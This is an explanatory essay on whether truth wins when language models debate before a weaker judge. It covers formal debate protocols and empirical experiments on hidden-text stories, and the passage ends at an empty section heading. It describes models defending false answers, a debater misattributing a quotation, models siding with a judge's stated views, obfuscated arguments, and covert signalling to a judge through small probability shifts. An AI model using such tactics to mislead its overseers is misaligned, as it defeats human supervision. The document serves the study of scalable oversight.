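# Whether truth has an advantage when language models persuade one another

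## The question and how experiments pose it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue fluently for wrong answers as well as right ones. AI safety researchers have proposed supervising such models through debate, in which two models defend opposing answers and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Debate works only if the side with the correct answer tends to win because it is correct. Researchers have been testing whether this happens since 2018, with conflicting results.

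In one debate from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two language models a science-fiction story and asked who the character Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. The first model defended the answer that she goes on a hike with her neighbour Eddie to prospect for uranium, finds nothing and has lunch. The second defended the answer that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike. The judge, a person who had not read the story, saw only the arguments and the passages the models quoted, and software marked which quotations actually appeared in the story. The second model quoted a real passage in which Eddie explains isotopes. The first replied that he does so at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking for the explanation. The judge correctly chose the prospecting answer, with 85% confidence.

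Another debate from the same experiments had the opposite result. The question was what Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul says he is looking for sources of protein, and the narrator says he himself is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The model with the false answer quoted the narrator's line word for word but attributed it to Paul. Its opponent rightly objected but quoted nothing that showed who was speaking. The judge leaned towards the false answer at 55% confidence, partly because the quotation was real.

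### The hope from 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based their proposal in *AI safety via debate* on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their zero-sum game, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human decides who won. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh the point once an agent raises it.

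Oversight of stronger models depends on truth having an advantage in debate. People can train a model by showing it how to do a task, and when they cannot do the task themselves, they can often still grade the result. Grading fails when the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the grader to notice. In debate, a second model as capable as the first looks for those flaws. This helps only if a model that points out a real flaw beats a model that denies it. If false answers survive attack as often as true ones, the verdict is not evidence of who is right. If false answers survive more often, training models to win would teach them to mislead their supervisors.

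Irving and colleagues hoped that, if the claim held, both players would do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they could, and they supported this hope with a formal analogy from complexity theory. They also said that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In OpenAI's summary for general readers, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving conceded that debate is not guaranteed to arrive at correct statements, and that people may be poor judges who believe what they want to believe.

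### Three things that "deceptive" covers

"Deceptive" has at least three uses in this literature. It can describe a model that defends a false answer because the researchers told it to, one that chooses to mislead, or one that is sincerely wrong.

Most debate experiments tell each model which side to argue. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, for instance, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one model give the factual answer to a question and another defend a falsehood, while a model of the same kind judged. Irving and colleagues did not intend to assign sides in their finished method, where nobody has to lie and both players may defend the same answer. But in their first test they chose in advance which player would be honest and which would lie. The players were two programs that could see a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not.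 Irving and colleagues reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy and a model trained to win would end up honest.

Instructions make for a clean comparison, though a model under orders to defend the wrong answer need not know that it is wrong. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, checked which answer their debating model would have given if left to itself. On text questions with no hidden source it chose correctly 84% of the time. On roughly one question in six, then, the copy with the false answer was arguing for what it would have said anyway. ("Believes", when researchers apply it to a model, usually means no more than this: the answer the model gives when somebody asks it directly.)

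Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, call deception strategic when a system can produce the truth but selectively produces falsehoods in response to instructions or rewards. This covers both lying on request and lying to win. An experiment that instructs a model to defend a falsehood shows how well it can do so, but not whether it would choose to. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) provides some evidence about that choice. Its models chose which side to argue to a judge whose described views conflicted with their own, and they tended to choose the judge's side.

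A model can also state a falsehood by honest mistake. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) put a false passage in the background reading of some models in a group. None of the models was told to deceive. An honest mistake can produce the same words as a lie, so *Rift* (2026) compared the internals of a model that hid an answer it knew with those of a model that had only ever learned the wrong answer.

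Papers define deception differently. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does not count ordinary errors, or confident argument for a position unless the model fabricates something or frames it misleadingly. By that standard, a debater that supports a false answer with real quotations has not yet deceived anyone, but the one that attributed the narrator's words to Paul has. A looser definition is more practical for comparing experiments: an argument is deceptive if the persuader has been told, or can tell, that the answer it supports is false.

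### Four designs

In a debate, two models argue for opposing verdicts before a judge. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds, in which both sides wrote at the same time and each argument was limited to 150 words. A more recent variant drops the fixed sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a proposer model offer its own solution to a problem and a critic agree or disagree with it before the judge ruled. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) also used a critic and assigned no model a wrong answer to defend, but they rewarded the critic when the judge rejected the solution.

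In consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Researchers usually assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Khan and colleagues give an example of what a judge loses without a second debater. The question was why nobody in a small town knows a man named Haron Gorka. Several passages in the story state that he is a visitor from another star, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name, and it left those passages out. The judge asked sensible questions and twice raised the possibility that Gorka was an interstellar visitor or a recluse, but still ended up leaning towards the false name.

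Some experiments study a lone persuader and a listener. This setup resembles consultancy, except that the listener typically starts with its own answer and the researchers check whether it changes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, discuss five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each, and then answer those five again. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tried to talk a listener model out of both right and wrong answers.

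In peer discussion, several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers, without a judge. Each model can both persuade the others and be persuaded by them. In Becker and colleagues' version, three models talk for up to five turns and decide by vote or consensus. Researchers often call peer discussion "multi-agent debate", so it is easy to confuse with debate before a judge.

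### What the scores measure

A persuader's win rate is the share of cases in which the judge picks its side, whatever the truth. Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. When two copies of one model debate from opposite sides, these numbers are tied together. One copy defends the correct answer, the other defends the wrong one, and the judge has to pick between them. So the judge is right whenever the true side wins, and only then:

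$$\text{judge accuracy} = \text{win rate of the true side} = 1 - \text{win rate of the false side}.$$

The copies are equally skilled, so any lasting difference in their success must come from the answers they defend. The truth advantage is the extra success a persuader has when it argues for the correct answer, other things being equal. Judge accuracy of 50% means there is no truth advantage, while 70% means the true side wins seven debates in ten. If the debaters are different models, their win rates depend on both their skill and which answer is correct, and researchers need something like chess's Elo ratings to separate the two effects.

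However, a judge can score 50% for more than one reason. Model judges often favour the argument in a particular position, so Khan and colleagues showed each debate to their model judges twice, with the order swapped. Under this design, a judge that always picks the first speaker scores 50% without weighing the arguments.

For consultancy the same reading takes a line of algebra. Let $s_T$ be the share of cases in which the consultant wins the judge over to a true answer, and $s_F$ the share in which it does so for a false one. With equal numbers of each,

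$$\text{judge accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_T + 1 - s_F), \quad\text{so}\quad s_T - s_F = 2 \times \text{judge accuracy} - 1.$$

A consultant that succeeds 80% of the time when right and 70% when wrong is very persuasive, and it leaves the judge at 55%.

A success rate for falsehoods alone cannot show whether truth has an advantage. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines persuasion success as the rate at which a listener adopts a false answer. A listener that adopts 60% of false answers is worryingly easy to persuade, but truth would have an advantage if the listener adopted 95% of true answers and none if it adopted 60%.

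Where there is no judge, researchers count how often models change their answers in each direction. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) separates the vulnerability rate, the probability that a model abandons a correct answer after reading its peers' answers, from the recovery rate, the probability that it corrects a wrong one. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) compares the two tendencies in a single figure, which falls below 1 when right answers are easier to overturn than wrong ones are to correct. A group can still lose accuracy when recovery is more likely than loss, if most of its models start out right. For example, if 80 of 100 models start out right, 10% of those abandon their answer and 30% of the other 20 recover, the group loses eight right answers and gains six.

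### What else could make the true side win

Suppose a judge picks the true side in 80% of debates between copies of one model. The true side may have won for reasons other than being right, and an experiment has to rule out three such explanations.

A judge that answers correctly after a debate may have known the answer already. The usual check is to ask it the question without any debate, as Khan and colleagues did with what they called a naive judge and Kenton and colleagues (2024) did with direct questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead asked each judge for its answer just before it read the debate and again afterwards. With GPT-5.2 as judge and no opinions planted in its instructions, accuracy was about 90% after the debate, but it had already been about 85% before.

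The true side may have had better evidence, since a text usually holds more support for what happens in it than for what does not, which gives a debater with the correct answer more to quote. Elasky and colleagues suspect that part of the benefit in hidden-text debates comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking of arguments, because the benefit weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Such an advantage is real, but it depends on quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, the false side could make up a story in which its answer is correct.

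Or the model may argue better for what it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models were more persuasive when they defended positions in line with their prior views. On most test questions a capable model believes the true answer, so an experiment that only compares true sides with false ones cannot separate the effect of truth from that of belief. Training may also contribute. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that their debating models had been trained to be honest, among other things, and that this might hamper whichever copy had to defend a falsehood. An advantage from either source would go to the side the model believes, even when that side is false. It might also disappear in a model that had learned to argue just as well for falsehoods.

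## Formal reasons why truth might win or lose

Mathematical models of debate assume that the debaters play as well as they can to win. The models leave out what a language model believes and how its developers trained it. The side with the true answer wins under some conditions, and most of the theory since 2018 concerns how hard those conditions are to meet.

### Shrinking the dispute

If a false conclusion follows validly from a set of sub-claims, at least one of the sub-claims must be false. Irving and colleagues use this to argue that honesty wins. The opponent points to the false sub-claim, the debater who made it has to defend it with smaller sub-claims, and one of those must be false too. This continues until the dispute is about something the judge can check.

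Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge cannot count them, so the rules require Alice to say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and her two figures must add up to her total. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so she has to misstate at least one of them. If she adds the extra prime to the upper half, Bob picks that half, and Alice has to split it the same way. After about twenty splits, a single number remains, which Alice counts as prime although it isn't. The judge tests that number and Bob wins. If Alice had given the right total, she could have given the right figures at every split, and Bob would have had no winning move.

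Irving and colleagues generalised the example with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources it takes to solve them. Their judge is an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In a debate with one move each, Alice makes a statement $x$, Bob replies with $y$, and $H$ rules on the question $q$. Alice can force a win exactly when

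$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement" and another "for every reply". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single agent and no opponent, the same judge could only check solutions to problems in NP, which most complexity theorists think is a much smaller class.

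Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, but the results do show what debate requires of the players. Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error. For that he needs the true counts, which may be as hard to get as the original answer. If he picks the wrong half, Alice is defending a true claim and wins even though her total is false. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never gets the last check wrong. The verdict depends entirely on that check, so one mistake there reverses it, however well both sides have played.

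### True facts and a wrong verdict

A real judge may run out of patience before the debaters have narrowed the dispute far enough. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debate as a game in which this can happen. Chance picks a state of the world, and both debaters see all of it. They choose their answers at the same time and then take turns to argue. The judge can run one experiment to check a fact about the world, and then divides the reward so that one side's gain is the other's loss. The better-rewarded debater's answer becomes the outcome, and the debate error is the distance between that answer and the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always makes this error zero.

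To get results they studied a stripped-down version, feature debate. Here the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function $f$ of them. An argument consists of revealing one feature, and each debater has $N$ turns. Nobody lies, because the judge can check any single feature and punish a lie that the opponent points out. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for every possible world and updates them correctly, arriving at the belief

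$$\hat f = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f \mid \text{revealed features}\,].$$

The judge's one weakness is that it treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. A debater's reward depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief, $\hat f$, than the opponent's answer is. Its best answer is therefore a forecast of that belief, whether or not that answer is true.

If $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, either debater can reveal them all without help, so the truth wins. If $f$ depends on $N + 1$ features, the truth is no longer guaranteed to win. In the worst case the error is as large as possible, and for some questions it averages one half.

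Kovařík and Carey constructed several questions on which debate goes badly. Suppose a plan is safe only if ten conditions all hold, and all ten do, but the judge gives each one even odds. A debater with five turns can show that five of them hold, which leaves the judge thinking the plan has a 1 in 32 chance of being safe, even if the opponent only talks about something else. If the answer depends instead on whether the number of true conditions is odd or even, the judge can know nine of the ten and still be at 50%. A debater can also stall by revealing a fact that looks fatal, which forces the other side to spend a turn on the equally unlikely fact that explains it away.

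Debate does better when each fact is independent evidence about a yes-or-no matter $X$, as with the pros and cons of buying a car. It is convenient to express the judge's belief as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Each fact $w_j$ then adds a fixed amount,

$$\mathrm{ev}_j = \log\frac{P(w_j \mid X=1)}{P(w_j \mid X=0)},$$

which is positive for facts that favour "yes" and negative for facts that favour "no". Each debater plays the strongest facts on its own side. The judge's final error, in log-odds, is the evidence left unused on one side minus the evidence left unused on the other.

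That difference can be large. In an invented case, a judge starts at even odds on whether a used car is sound. Eight findings from an inspection are each twice as likely if the car is sound, and two are each four times as likely if it is defective. The debaters can also cite irrelevant facts, such as the car's colour. All ten findings together give odds of $2^8/4^2 = 16$ to 1 that the car is sound, a probability of 94%. But if each side can reveal only two findings, the judge hears two weak ones in favour and two strong ones against. The odds become $2^2/4^2$, or 1 to 4, so the judge gives the car a 20% chance of being sound, even though both debaters told the truth and the judge calculated correctly.

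| Facts each side reveals | Odds that the car is sound | Judge's belief that it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Making a debate slightly longer can make its result less accurate, though further turns can then improve it. Kovařík and Carey prove that in debates of this kind the only equilibrium is for both sides to announce the judge's eventual belief. So with two turns each, both debaters would say 20%, although both know the right figure is 94%.

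They also suggest a practical test, which is to swap the order of the speakers. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The car example would pass this test because the order makes no difference when the evidence is independent.

Their other favourable case has a judge with limited bandwidth, who learns only one binary digit of a feature from each argument, much as one might learn which city a person lives in but not the address. Suppose that each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, and let $L$ bound how far the answer can vary across all worlds. After $N$ rounds the error is then at most

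$$\frac{L}{2^{\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor}},$$

which is $L/16$ after 16 rounds and $L/1024$ after 100. The judge gets close to the truth long before hearing everything, because no late argument can matter much. The car example has no such limit on what the unheard facts can do.

Feature debate makes debate look less effective in one respect, because its debaters can only reveal single facts, whereas Alice in the prime-counting game makes large claims that commit her to smaller ones. Kovařík and Carey consider such commitments critical to making debate work. The model also makes debate look more effective in another respect, since its judge has no false beliefs and is immune to manipulation.

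### Flaws that nobody can find

Commitments help only if the opponent can find the false one. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that people often can't. In its experiments, people debated physics problems before judges who had passed a short critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The dishonest debater could often construct what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither side can find.

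They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can pick some number $X$ and claim that no prime factor is below $X$ and none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number.

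To apply the trick to any false statement $F$, a debater picks a statement $A$ that has an even chance of being true and claims both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Together they imply $F$. Exactly one of them is false, namely the conditional if $A$ is true and $A$ itself otherwise. The debater can split each of these claims in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, of which one is false. An opponent who guesses at every step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

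Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest opponent would say of an obfuscated one. In both cases, the judge checks a step or two and finds them correct. If the judge then trusts the argument, obfuscated arguments win, and if the judge distrusts it, complicated truths lose. The honest debater could avoid this by convincing the judge that a flaw, if there were one, would be easy to find. That may be possible in the RSA example, since factoring is known to be hard. In the physics problems, the reason for thinking so was often an expert's feel for which approaches get messy, which a debater can't easily prove to a layperson.

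Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify step by step themselves. Their evidence came from their own project's debates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the difficulty arises in any subject, not only physics, where constructing an argument is easier than finding the mistake in it.

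### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

One solution is for Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that people could check if they had the time, as in the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). Bob checks the steps, and if he finds a wrong one, the judge rules on that step alone. The honest side can win with polynomial effort even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. However, the protocol requires Alice to produce a complete, checkable argument, and a debater who knows something by experience or intuition may not have one.

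*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to shrinking the dispute, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, now called the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. When the debate reaches the lowest level, a human judgement settles it.

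The rewards remove the incentive to obfuscate. Alice first earns a reward if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer. After that, if she correctly identifies whether his estimates are too high or too low, she gains in proportion to the size of his errors, and he loses the same amount. Human judgement is available only in the last round, so before then Bob's estimate for a claim is compared with what his estimates for its sub-claims imply.

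Suppose Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten and neither player knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she earns little. If she hides the flaw among ten again in the next round, he is off by about one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can produce estimates that she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, and that he needs only moderately more computing power than she has to do so.

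An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob could use the same vagueness against a true argument. If her conclusion requires all ten sub-claims to hold, he can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. None of his estimates is off by more than ten points, yet together they deny her conclusion completely. The protocol therefore works for a true answer only if Alice can find a stable argument for it. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

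$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The argument from ten necessary sub-claims has $\rho = 10$. If 60 out of 90 studies find a drug effective, the claim that most of them do has $\rho = 4$, because someone would have to overturn 15 of the 60, or a quarter of them, to remove the majority. With 600 out of 900 studies, $\rho$ would still be 4, whereas an argument that needs 900 steps to be right has $\rho = 900$.

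If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it, she can secure a positive reward whatever strategy Bob uses. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her reward low, whether or not her argument is stable. She also loses when the only arguments she can find for a true answer are unstable. This is cautious, but it means that truth has no advantage on such questions. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might submit those parts to a computer proof checker.

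Their result holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be misled on particular ones. They intend it as one part of a wider safety case for debate. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to averages with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice lists her sub-claims and says which are true. Bob may object that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but fewer than half do. Then at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, and Bob has about a one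 in four chance of picking one of them. If she had said 50 of 99, a single miscounted paper would overturn the majority, so Bob could object that her conclusion was too sensitive.

Bob can catch a lie without knowing where the flaw is. With $d$ levels of sub-claims, he succeeds with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, while an honest Alice with a stable argument always wins. For $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64 per debate, so a liar has less than a 1% chance of surviving 300 debates. With 99 sub-claims at each level, checking every branch would take almost a million checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it has access only to human judges' answers and not to how they reach them. Sensitive arguments therefore limit this whole approach, not just one set of rules. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols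 with a single prover and no opponent, one of which has a similar robustness condition.

These guarantees concern only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can win and still use its reports to tell the judge something unrelated to the question. In their model, the debater shifts its probability estimates by amounts too small to make it lose the debate. Each shift conveys little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

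### An attempt to train the protocol

The theorems prove that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, very small by current standards. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over repeated checks.

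Guan and Hou updated the estimator every training round, using a score that penalises the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers. This schedule follows the theory's requirement that the estimator adapt to the prover, but the rewards differ from those in the original game, where the estimator's reward is the opposite of the prover's.

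The estimator and prover learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from that of the untrained model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also had unstable estimators and prover rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

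Several of the theory's assumptions failed together. The prover did not produce coherent arguments, let alone stable ones, and the estimator was not well calibrated. The judge's feedback was also noisy, and Guan and Hou think that poor sub-claims made it noisier, leaving both models less to learn from. They call the failure structural, not merely a matter of scale. That is hard to accept, because the limitations they list include small models, limited computing power and shallow debates. They also say that the result does not refute the protocol. The prover barely changed during training, so the experiment cannot show what a capable prover would learn to do. Guan and Hou also did not construct arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

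## Debates over a text the judge cannot see

Most of the evidence that truth has an advantage in practice comes from debates about a story that only the debaters have read. These debates are much simpler than the theorists' protocols. The judge knows less than the debaters, as a supervisor of stronger models would, but the experimenters know the right answer. Nearly all of these experiments use stories and questions from QuALITY. Its hard questions are ones that people answer correctly with unlimited time but that most people get wrong when they have only 45 seconds with the story.

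### Debates between people

The first tests used people as both debaters and judges, and found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had people who knew a passage write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Reading the two arguments did not make judges more accurate. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of replies, in which professional writers attacked the existing arguments and earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their side. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

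These judges could also look at the passage for a few minutes, so they didn't depend on the debaters. In the follow-up, the judges who saw no arguments still saw the quotations that the writers had picked out, so the result shows only that adding arguments to those quotations didn't help.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the passage from the judge. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The judge could question the debaters and end the debate at any point, and incurred a small penalty for each extra round. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a format the paper introduced as a baseline. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges were equally accurate in both formats.

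Michael and colleagues also found that in 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies judges got wrong, the consultant had withheld relevant evidence. More skilled debaters should miss less, and more skilled consultants should hide evidence better. If so, debate should improve as models become more capable, and consultancy should get worse.

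### Picking the most persuasive draft

Khan and colleagues tested that prediction with language models in the experiments that produced the debates about Teena and Paul. They used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. The judge chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that annotators found most tempting.

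The program that checked quotations ignored capitalisation and punctuation, and the judge was told to trust only quotations the program had labelled verified. The debaters were told to present their case in the first round, criticise their opponent's in the second and defend their own in the third.

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to make a debater more persuasive. The debater wrote N drafts of each argument. Another model, which had not seen the story either, read each draft next to a dummy reply from the opponent and gave the probability that it would pick the debater's side. The draft with the highest probability went into the debate. The procedure did not reward a draft for being true. In the main experiments, the debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, and N was 16.

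| Judge | Accuracy unaided | In consultancy | In debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading. The human judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. When they only read the finished transcript, they were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of questions and got 94% of those right. Letting them question the debaters did not improve their accuracy.

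The mistakes resembled those in the human debates. In two-thirds of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. In three-quarters of the consultancies they judged wrongly, the judges had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant.

### Truth measured in Elo points

Khan and colleagues needed to measure persuasiveness without relying on the right answers, because a supervisor of stronger models would not know them. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters built from four models. The debaters used different amounts of best-of-N selection or of a second method, in which a debater revises its argument after reading a critique. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides. The researchers used the win rates to calculate an Elo rating for each debater. As in chess,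 the difference between two debaters' ratings predicts how often each will beat the other.

They then used the right answers to split each rating in two. A debater's correct rating, $E^C$, measures how well it does when it argues for the right answer, and its incorrect rating, $E^I$, how well it does when it argues for the wrong one. If debater 1 has the right answer and debater 2 the wrong one, the predicted win rate for the truth is

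$$\omega = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2^I - E_1^C)/400}}.$$

When a debater faces a copy of itself, both ratings belong to the same model, and the gap between them is the truth advantage. Solving for the gap gives

$$E^C - E^I = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}.$$

If the truth wins 76% of the time, its odds are 0.76 to 0.24, or about 3.2 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 3.2 is about 0.5, and multiplying that by 400 gives the truth an advantage of about 200 points. The 88% that human judges reached corresponds to about 350 points.

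Two of the models also differed in skill by roughly 200 points. Averaged over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same selection was rated −60. If the truth were worth 200 points to both, GPT-3.5-Turbo with the right answer would win only about half its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with the wrong one. Its real chances were probably worse, because the truth was worth less to weaker debaters. A truth advantage of this size protects the judge only if the debaters are about equally skilled. In an earlier project at the AI company Anthropic, judges also became much less accurate when one debater was stronger than the other (Radhakrishnan, 2023, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*).

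The experiment became influential because it found that the more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger the gap between its ratings when arguing for correct and incorrect answers. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Given the rating formula, this is the same finding on a different scale, but the new questions make it a replication. The finding also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, even though GPT-4-Turbo had selected the drafts. People were also less accurate when they judged two lower-rated debaters.

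However, the ratings depended more on which model was debating than on how much selection its drafts had gone through. More capable models also understand a long story better and find more useful quotations in it, and the stronger debaters did use more and longer verified quotations. So the trend combines the effect of capability with the effect of optimisation for persuasion, and only the second is relevant to what would happen if developers trained models to win debates. Choosing the best of 16 or 32 drafts is also a weaker form of optimisation than training, which can teach a model arguments it would otherwise never have written.

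### The consultant the judge believed

In consultancy, by contrast, Khan and colleagues found that the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, which left more room for selection to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

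Julian Michael, who led the human debates, pointed out a problem with this comparison in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The model judge was far too easy to exploit, since it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge like that cannot be accurate, whatever the consultant does. Let $w$ be the share of all cases in which the consultant wins the judge over, which is the average of its success rate with true answers, $s_T$, and with false ones, $s_F$. For any $w$ above one half, the judge does best if it accepts every true answer, so that all its refusals fall on false ones. Then $s_T = 1$ and $s_F = 2w - 1$, and

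$$\text{judge accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 + 1 - (2w-1)\bigr) = \tfrac{3}{2} - w.$$

A judge that agrees with the consultant 90% of the time is right at most 60% of the time. At 95% agreement the limit is 55%, and at 100% it is 50%, which is no better than chance. This arithmetic explains part of the decline in accuracy. A consultant that wins over a trusting judge more often lowers the limit on the judge's accuracy, even if its extra persuasiveness helps true and false answers equally. Debate has no such limit, because even a trusting judge has to reject one of the two debaters.

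Other results in the same paper suggest that the judge was too trusting. When it had more rounds to question the consultant, it agreed less often and became more accurate. The human judges were harder to fool and scored 78% in consultancy, 10 points below their accuracy in debate. Having an opponent therefore helps even when the judge is not gullible, but the size of the gap for model judges probably depends on their gullibility.

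### Debaters trained to win

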